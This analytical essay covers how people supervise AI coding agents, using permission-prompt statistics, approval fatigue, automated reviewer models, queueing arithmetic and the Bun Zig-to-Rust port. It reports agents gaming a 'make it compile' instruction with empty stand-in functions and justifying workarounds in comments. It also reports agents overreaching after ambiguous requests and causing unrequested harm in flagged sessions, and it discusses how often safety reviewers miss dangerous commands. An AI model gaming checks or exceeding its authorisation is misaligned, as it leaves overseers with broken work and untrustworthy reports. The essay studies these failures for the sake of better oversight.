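Neither study measures autonomy as the share of problems an agent solves alone, because a turn without a question may contain a wrong guess. But the corrections don't prove that the agent should have asked. The median turn in SWE-chat lasted about 20 seconds. If a wrong attempt wastes 20 seconds of computing and a question would take the user a minute to answer, guessing can make sense, as long as the user notices the mistake and corrects it.

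### Permission prompts and questions

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or reach the network. Fixed rules trigger these prompts, whether or not the model is unsure what to do. The model itself decides when to ask a clarifying question, such as which of two designs the user prefers. Automatic approval removes only the permission prompts, so a user who has turned it on may get as many questions as before.

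Coding agents use permission prompts to request authority to act. They present plans both to get approval and to check whether they have understood what the user wants. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

Information theory gives a rough measure of the difference. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information if both answers are equally likely, and less if one is more likely. At these approval rates, the reply to a permission prompt carries about 0.19 bits on average and the reply to a plan about 0.96, five times as much. A user who rejects a plan can also explain what is wrong with it.

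Permission prompts also often give the user little to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they show the command rather than its effects, and gives the example of a command to run a setup script, which looks routine but doesn't reveal what the script will do.

Most of Claude's own stops were closer to questions, since missing credentials and approvals accounted for less than a quarter of them. Users, by contrast, interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Less often, they already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

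Developers want coding agents to ask for both approval and clarification. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

### What the knowledge model can explain

Garicano's model fits the increase in questions on complex tasks. An agent with fixed knowledge z refers a share e^(−λz) of its problems to the level above, where λ is the predictability of the work. Halving λ turns this share into its square root, so an agent that refers 4% of problems in routine work would refer 20% in work that is half as predictable. But a complex task also contains more decisions, which Anthropic didn't count, so Claude could ask more often without asking about a larger share of them.

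Anthropic's later *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classifies decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. This split resembles a hierarchy in which the agent handles the problems it knows and the person handles the rest, but people may also decide what to build because it is their project, even when the agent could have planned it just as well.

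Claude also rated each user's expertise at the task, from novice to expert. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert to about twelve. Someone who knows the subject can put more of what the agent needs into the first instruction, which leaves less to ask about later. But experts also do different work. After controlling for the kind of task, its value, the model and the user's occupation, Anthropic found only 9% more actions for each step up the five-level scale. That compounds to about 41% more actions for experts than for novices, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

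Experts recovered more often when sessions ran into trouble, as one would expect of better problem solvers. Of these sessions, 15% of those with experts ended in success that Anthropic could verify, for example through passing tests, compared with 4% of those with novices. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. However, Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript and counted catching the agent's mistakes as a sign of expertise, so the method may explain part of the link between expertise and success.

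Interruptions only partly fit the model. A user who interrupts to supply missing context is passing knowledge down, but the worker in Garicano's model would have asked for it. Permission prompts don't fit at all, because a worker in the model who knows a solution applies it without asking permission. The doubling in automatic approval is therefore not evidence that the agent knew more.

### Avoiding prompts or trusting the agent

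Checking a permission prompt is worth a user's time if

q · d · D > t

Here q is the chance the action is harmful, d is the chance the user would notice, D is the time she would lose if it were harmful, and t is the time it takes to check. She may switch to automatic approval because t adds up over hundreds of prompts, or because she has learned that q is very small. Either would make automatic approval more common among experienced users.

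Users often say they approve actions automatically to avoid answering prompts. In the small study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used the "Always Allow" button simply to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of problems, 80 of which involved automatic approval. It says users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

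The rules users write for themselves suggest the same. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. Someone who had learned that the agent runs tests safely could have allowed only the tests, but a narrow rule takes more thought to write and doesn't stop the other prompts.

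People also seem to supervise agents less on complex tasks. In the records from other companies' software, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. If people supervised less because they knew the agent was reliable, we would expect them to supervise hard tasks more. Anthropic's explanation is partly that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, although complex tasks may also come from more experienced users.

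The increase in interruptions suggests trust, or at least a different way of supervising. Users who approve everything automatically and then interrupt are still watching. But a user in manual mode can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, so some interruptions may replace refusals. Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without stepping in, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

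Data from Anthropic's own staff are better evidence for trust. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. They may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, but Anthropic didn't isolate this effect.

Trust alone does not easily explain the results of the survey by Wu and colleagues. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how much they approve. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61%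 often approved some actions without close review. These figures are self-reported and come from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general.

On balance, the desire to be rid of prompts seems to explain more of the automatic approval than trust does, but the comparison between new and experienced users can't settle the matter. An experimenter would have to change one thing at a time:

| Change | If users are avoiding prompts | If users have learned to trust the agent |
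|---|---|---|
| Prompts become quicker to check, and the agent stays the same | Fewer use automatic approval | Little change |
| The agent makes a serious mistake, and the prompts stay the same | Little change | Fewer use automatic approval |
| A more reliable model replaces the old one without notice | Little change | More use it, once they have seen the difference |

Ordinary records could also help if they showed how many prompts each person had answered, and how many mistakes they had seen, before changing the setting. Newer records will be harder to interpret because on 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making automated review, rather than prompts, the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. A session without manual approval may therefore not reflect the user's choice.

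### Rare errors and approval fatigue

Suppose one action in 2,000 destroys work that takes 1,000 minutes to restore, an average loss of 30 seconds per action. A user who spends 15 seconds on each prompt and catches 90% of the harmful actions prevents an average loss of 27 seconds per prompt, so checking is worthwhile. She still approves more than 99.9% of the actions. We therefore can't conclude from a 97% approval rate that the prompts are useless, or even that users are careless.

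She learns little from experience about a danger this rare. After watching 1,000 actions without a disaster, she may trust the agent to avoid even the most serious errors, but at these odds she had a 61% chance of seeing none.

If she stops reading the prompts, they take more of her time than they save. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people face so many prompts that they no longer look closely at what they approve. If she clicks through each prompt in 2 seconds and notices only 5% of the harmful actions, she saves 1.5 seconds per prompt on average, less than the 2 seconds she spends.

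An experiment commissioned by Anthropic suggests that 5% is plausible. A research company paid 1,053 people to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 13.6% refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline could reflect tiredness, or 50 harmless prompts may have taught people to expect another. Either way, each additional prompt takes the user a few seconds and also weakens their attention to the others, so a company that adds prompts for trivial actions can make its users less safe.

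Garicano's model includes none of this, since the worst a worker can do in it is fail to produce. A machinist who wrecks the machine while applying a solution he was sure of costs the firm far more than one unit of output, but the model can't represent that loss. It therefore leaves out the time that problem solvers spend guarding against such damage. If an agent needs five approvals during a ten-minute task and each takes 15 seconds to check, one person can serve at most eight agents, even if the agents know how to do everything.

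### Handing routine approvals to a second model

With automated review, a second model, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions. It allows routine actions and blocks those that look dangerous. When an action is blocked, the agent can try something else or ask the user. This applies management by exception to permissions, and it spares the user most of the prompts she would have approved anyway.

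Anthropic ran the automated reviewer on the same dangerous commands that its paid testers had seen. The counts below follow from the totals it published:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

The reviewer blocked 89% of the commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so showing them every command as well would have stopped only six more. In the example of the destroyed work, a check that blocked the same share would reduce the average loss from 30 seconds per action to 3.3 without taking any of the user's time.

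The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers guarding their own databases may do better. Anthropic also has a product to sell. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026).

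Anthropic found a similar difference in real use, though the evidence is less direct. It looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

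A reviewing model also has to work out what the user has authorised, and more technical knowledge doesn't necessarily help with that. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated systems missed some cases where an agent went too far after a deliberately ambiguous request. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. These changes are rare enough for a person to give each one full attention, especially if she no longer has to approve the routine ones.

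Other arrangements reduce the number of prompts without leaving the judgment to a model. A user can approve a whole plan instead of each step, or confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can act freely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, but notes that a sandbox protects the user only if somebody has set up its boundary correctly.

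Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. More than half of the answers were requests for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. Being able to undo an action can matter more than making it less likely to go wrong. If a backup cut the time needed to restore the destroyed work from 1,000 minutes to ten, the average loss would fall to 0.3 seconds per action, and no prompt would be worth the time it takes to read.

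## One engineer supervising about fifty agent workflows

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the software engineer Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and the work took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner used about 50 workflows, which are scripts that start many copies of Claude and pass work between them. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each, so one engineer was supervising about 64 agents.

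Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that the company hadn't yet released. Anthropic therefore has an interest in the story. Sumner describes what he did before and during the work, but not how often the agents asked him anything, so we can't tell from the port how autonomous they were in the sense of Garicano's model.

### Preparation, checks and interventions

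Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Bun's Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. The Rust code also had to state how long each piece of memory stays in use, which the Zig code often didn't. A workflow worked this out for the code's data structures, with two agents reviewing each proposal, and stored the answers in a second file. More agents then checked the two files for conflicts, and Sumner read the guide himself.

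The engineer tested the rules on three files before he let the agents start on all 1,448. One agent translated the files by the rules, another translated them as an experienced Rust engineer would, and a third turned the differences into new rules (Anthropic, 2026, *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*). The trial exposed two serious problems that could otherwise have spread through the whole program.

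During the port, one agent wrote each change and at least two others tried to find faults in it. The reviewers saw the change without the author's reasoning and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, they caught a change that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice. The compiler and Bun's own tests came next. The tests make over a million checks, and because they are written in a third language, they work on both the old and new versions. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had made sure the tests were really running.

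For most of the 11 days, the engineer read the agents' output, looking for problems. When he found one, he usually had Claude change the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand. About two minutes into the first full run, for example, agents sharing one copy of the code began to undo one another's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, he told the agents to get every part of the program to compile, and they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and within a few hours the agents had stopped doing both.

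Sumner doesn't mention any agent asking him about these problems. In Garicano's model, a supervisor can wait for questions because her workers know when they are stuck. Sumner had to look for problems himself, and he would have had to do so even if the agents had never asked him anything.

He later counted 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. At Anthropic's public prices, the computing would have cost about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

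### A time budget for fifty agents

Suppose 50 agents work at the same time and take all their questions to one engineer, who needs 3 minutes to answer each one. She can answer 20 questions an hour, so each agent can ask one every 2.5 hours.

If each agent meets a problem every 10 minutes, 50 agents meet 300 an hour. The engineer needs 3 minutes for each problem and can handle only 20 an hour, so the agents have to solve at least 93% alone. Garicano's formula for the span of control gives the same answer. In this case h, the engineer's time per problem divided by the time between an agent's problems, is 3/10, or 0.3. For a span of 50, agents can pass up at most 1/(0.3 × 50), or 6.7%, of their problems.

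This budget is generous, because it assumes that the engineer does nothing but answer questions. If she spends half of each hour reading output, as a supervisor like Sumner might, each agent can ask only one question every five hours. Approval prompts would also take up her time unless she let the agents approve their own actions. If the agents run around the clock and she spends all eight hours of her workday answering questions, each agent can ask an average of one question every 7.5 hours, and some questions wait until morning.

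Quicker answers would save the engineer time unless the agents asked correspondingly more questions. If each answer took 90 seconds and the agents asked twice as often, she would be as busy as before. The same can happen to managers in the two-level model of manufacturing firms.

### How one question delays the other agents

The engineer also needs some slack, because questions don't arrive evenly. In a simple queue with random arrivals and answering times, the average wait before she starts on a question is

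ρ/(1 − ρ) × the average time per answer

where ρ is her load, the share of her time that answers take up. The table applies this to the 50 agents and adds the delay that one more question causes to everybody else.

| Load | Each agent asks once every | Average wait | Agents waiting or getting an answer | Extra delay to the others from one more question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours | 3 minutes | 1 | 6 minutes |
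| 80% | 3.1 hours | 12 minutes | 4 | 1 hour |
| 90% | 2.8 hours | 27 minutes | 9 | 4.5 hours |
| 95% | 2.6 hours | 57 minutes | 19 | 19 hours |

The last column is the total over all the other agents. A question that takes 3 minutes delays every later question that arrives before the queue next empties. When the engineer is busy half the time, the queue soon empties and few agents are delayed. When the engineer is busy 95% of the time, the queue can take hours to empty, and many agents each lose a few minutes. An agent that weighs only its own wait against the value of an answer will therefore ask too often, just as a growing site in the German firms left the other sites less of the chief executive's time.

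The formula assumes that questions arrive at the same rate however many agents are waiting. With only 50 agents, the rate falls as the queue grows, because a waiting agent can't ask anything else. If each agent works for an average of 2.5 hours before asking a question, the engineer is busy about 90% of the time, the average wait is about 15 minutes, and around five agents are stopped at any moment. If each agent works for only 75 minutes before asking, she never catches up, the average wait is 72 minutes, and half of the agents are stopped.

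An agent can keep working, though. In the process Anthropic recommends, an agent that can't confidently translate a passage marks it, gives a reason and moves on, and a later stage deals with it. This saves the agent's time but not the engineer's, and it works best when nothing else depends on the passage.

Leaving agents to judge how busy the engineer is would be risky. In one experiment, You and colleagues told language models that an expert would take 10 seconds to reply instead of 0, with no score penalty for the delay. One model asked 8 percentage points less often, two others asked less often by under 2 percentage points, and a fourth asked slightly more often. The workflow could instead hold back minor questions when the queue is long, which doesn't depend on how agents respond to delays.

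### Answers that every agent can use

Unlike in Garicano's model, the same problems keep coming up when agents translate code from one programming language to another, so the engineer can write an answer into the shared instructions once and every agent has it. Anthropic recommends that when reviewers keep finding the same mistake, the engineer add a sentence to the rules and have the agents redo the affected files.

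Sumner spent three hours in discussion, or about 7.5 seconds for each of the 1,448 files. In the same time, he could have answered 60 questions at 3 minutes each. The discussion saved him time if it prevented more than about one question for every 24 files, not counting the time he spent reading and revising the rules.

Whether it pays to ask before starting depends on how far a wrong guess would spread. Suppose that an agent's guess has a chance q of being wrong, and that by the time somebody notices, the agents have used it in m files, each of which costs R to redo. Asking first costs A. Guessing costs nothing if the guess is right, and A + mR if it is wrong, because somebody then has to ask anyway. It pays to ask first when

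mR > A(1 − q)/q

Suppose a question costs $20, including the interruption, and redoing a file costs $10. The $10 is only a guess, because the whole port cost about $114 per file, and most of that went to later stages or to files that nobody had to redo. If the agent's own answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the agent should ask first when the mistake would spread to more than 18 files. At a 50% chance, the threshold falls to two files. For a rule that applies to all 1,448 files, asking is worthwhile even if the chance of a wrong answer is 1 in 500.

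It is hard to know at the start which questions matter, and a trial on three files is a quick way to find out. Another way is to do the whole job and throw away the result. Anthropic describes how Mike Krieger, who co-leads one of its teams, had agents turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He discarded the first two full migrations, using their results to revise the rules, and kept the third. When R is low, finding mistakes this way can take less of a person's time than thinking of every question in advance.

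Agents can get some answers without asking a person. At one point, the Rust version of Bun had about 16,000 compiler errors. An engineer who spent 3 minutes explaining each one would have needed 800 hours, about three times as long as the whole port took. Instead, the compiler listed the errors, and 64 agents worked through the list. This is possible only where a machine can check whether the work is correct, which is one reason Anthropic considers migrations especially suitable for agents.

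### When a stored answer is out of date or doesn't fit

A stored answer can go on causing mistakes after it has stopped being true. Suppose that agents use it u times a week, that there is a small chance δ each week that it goes out of date, and that every use after that costs E. If the engineer checks it every T weeks, at a cost of A, the checks cost A/T a week. An answer that goes out of date stays wrong for half an interval on average, so the mistakes cost EuδT/2 a week. The total is lowest when

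T = √(2A/(Euδ))

Suppose that agents use an answer 50 times a week and that it has a 2% chance of going out of date each week. If the engineer needs 3 minutes to check it and each mistake from using an outdated answer wastes 10 minutes, she should check it about every five days. Checks and mistakes would then take about 8 minutes a week in total, compared with 150 minutes if the agents asked her every time. If they used the answer four times as often, she should check it twice as often, but the time spent per use would halve. Answers that are used more often therefore need more frequent checks, but they are also more worth maintaining.

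The calculation assumes that nobody notices the problem between checks. Tests can catch many mistakes sooner, but they missed one temporary value in Bun. A setting in the Zig code determined how much storage the program reserved for long filenames at a time. An agent used 64 as a placeholder, with a comment that a later stage would supply the proper value. The placeholder was still there after the merge, and it reduced the maximum number of filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Sumner lists this among the 19 faults. An expiry date on the placeholder, or a test that failed until somebody replaced it, would have helped more than the comment.

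An answer can also be up to date and still not fit the case. The instruction to get everything to compile was clear enough to Sumner, but the agents satisfied it with empty functions. Checking whether agents followed the rules won't catch this kind of mistake, because they did. Somebody also has to check whether the result is what the engineer wanted.

Sharing answers can also make agents less independent. At the software company Slack, the agents that investigate security alerts all read the same journal of findings, decisions and open questions. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* warns that agents that share too much are prone to confirmation bias. A wrong answer in the journal could mislead the agents that were supposed to check it.

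### A stronger model between the agents and the engineer

The engineer can also put a stronger model between herself and the agents. In *Queues and Hierarchies*, an extra level delays the tasks that have to pass through it. With AI agents, however, the extra level can reduce delays even for those tasks if the engineer is busy enough.

When the engineer is at 95% load, a question takes an hour from start to finish, including the wait. If a stronger model first spends a minute on every question and settles 60% of them, she gets 7.6 questions an hour instead of 19, and her load falls to 38%. The questions that still reach her take about 6 minutes, including the minute with the model. But if she had been getting only four questions an hour to begin with, adding the model would have increased the time for those that needed her from 3.8 minutes to 4.3.

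The saving is smaller if the model answers the easy questions. If the remaining questions take her 6 minutes each, her load falls only to 76%, and the average wait is 19 minutes.

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a weaker model gains from consulting a stronger one. A version of Google's Gemini Flash did the work, and the larger Gemini Pro gave advice. A small separate program decided when to ask, based on how far the task had got, whether the latest output contained an error, and whether the agent had already received advice. It learned from earlier tasks when advice was worth its price. The table gives the results for 50 software tasks, averaged over three runs.

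| Who decides when to ask | Questions per task | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, Flash works alone | 0 | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| The agent system itself | 0.41 | 29.3% | $15.77 |
| Chance | 2.53 | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| Fixed rules based on Anthropic's advice | 2.75 | 41.3% | $21.50 |
| The trained program | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| The trained program, with a higher price per question | 1.55 | 29.3% | $16.63 |
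| Nobody, Pro works alone | 0 | 62.0% | $45.90 |

With the trained program, the pair closed about two thirds of the gap between Flash and Pro for less than half the cost of using Pro alone. Each solved task cost 28% less than with Flash alone. On a set of customer service tasks, the success rate rose from 72.5% to 93.3%, compared with 98.3% for Pro alone. On a mixed set of tasks in a computer terminal, it rose less, from 21.3% to 34.7%, and the fixed rules did just as well as the trained program.

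Questions asked at random moments helped far less than the same number asked at well-chosen ones. When the agent system decided for itself when to ask, it rarely did, and 77% of its questions on the software tasks came in the last third of the work. Those few questions seem to have been useful, since the system solved as many tasks as the trained program did at the higher price while asking about a quarter as many questions. With only 50 tasks, though, small differences between these arrangements could be due to chance.

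When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the price of a question, the program asked less often and the agent solved fewer tasks. This is the immediate effect, before the agent's knowledge changes. The response could differ in practice because they calculated the policy for each new price from tasks they had already recorded, without retraining the program.

In their results, the main reason for 58% of the pair's failures on software tasks, or about 30% of all attempts, was that Flash had ignored relevant advice. People checked a sample and confirmed that the advice had reached the agent. Garicano's model rules out this problem because his workers always apply the answer they get. An engineer whose agents ignored her would spend her 3 minutes on advice and still get the wrong result. In customer service, the agent ignored less than 7% of the advice.

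Anthropic reports gains from its advisor tool but not how often the weaker model uses it. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, the small Haiku model scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with advice from Opus. On a set of programming problems, Sonnet with an advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. The two Sonnet runs had different prompts and reasoning settings, so the advice may not explain the whole difference.

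In the model of *BaRe-Mem* (2026), bad advice can pull an agent away from a right answer, so the more often a weaker agent is right on its own, the more reason it needs to trust an advisor before consulting it.

Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* describes three levels of models, but there the questions go from the top level down. An expensive model directs the investigation and sends questions to four cheap ones, which search the company's data. A medium-priced model, the critic, checks their findings and passes a summary of the credible ones to the director, so the most expensive model reads the least. This arrangement doesn't rely on the cheap models to identify tasks beyond their ability. In one investigation, an agent judged that a program was handling passwords and keys safely, but the critic found that one of them was exposed.

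By the time Slack published its figures, the critic had scored 170,000 findings and rated slightly more than a quarter of them below "plausible". The critic is a model rating other models' work, and Slack doesn't report how often it was right, what the system costs or how many cases go to staff. The staff now supervise investigations instead of gathering evidence themselves.

### Questions for the engineer alone

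Questions about preferences and permission still need a person. The advisor in the experiment by Sowietzki and colleagues saw the task and the record of the work so far, so it couldn't supply a preference missing from both. If the agent with the sales report asked such an advisor which time zone to use, the advisor could only make a better guess. It might present that guess as the answer, and then the question would never reach the person who knew.

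Some decisions about Bun needed a person, including whether to rewrite it, whether to do so all at once, and whether to keep the old structure. A model could have generated arguments for either side of each, but Sumner and his team would have to maintain the result. Sumner also decided to merge the code before he was confident enough to release it to users.

These questions limit how much a stronger model can increase the engineer's span of control. If 40% of questions need her and every question takes the same time, she can serve at most two and a half times as many agents, however good the model is. Writing down her preferences would raise that limit.

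### Interventions in longer tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the previous six months, OpenAI researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person an estimated 4 to 8 hours. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded. The figure excludes tasks that failed or had an unclear outcome. It also doesn't show how long the interventions took, or whether the agent asked for help or the researcher stepped in unprompted.

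OpenAI reports that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. Some of this increase would happen even if an hour of a long task were no harder than an hour of a short one. If each hour of work had an 11% chance of needing an intervention, half of all six-hour tasks would need at least one, as would 94% of 24-hour tasks. As with Claude Code's questions on complex tasks, we could separate the effects of length and difficulty only by counting the decisions in each task.

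At a rate like this, 50 agents would overwhelm one engineer if they worked fast. Suppose each agent finishes a six-hour task in an hour, and half of the tasks need one 3-minute intervention. The engineer would face 25 interventions an hour but have time for only 20. If the agents took two hours per task, interventions would fill about 63% of her time.

Few people at OpenAI seem to supervise close to 50 agents. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That is an average over people who use agents very differently, and researchers also have fewer of the advantages Sumner had. His agents could compare every file with a working original and use a test suite to check whether they had finished.

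Researchers at OpenAI now ask one another for less help. They post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents now handle many of those problems. The questions left for people may be harder, but OpenAI hasn't published how long people take to answer them.
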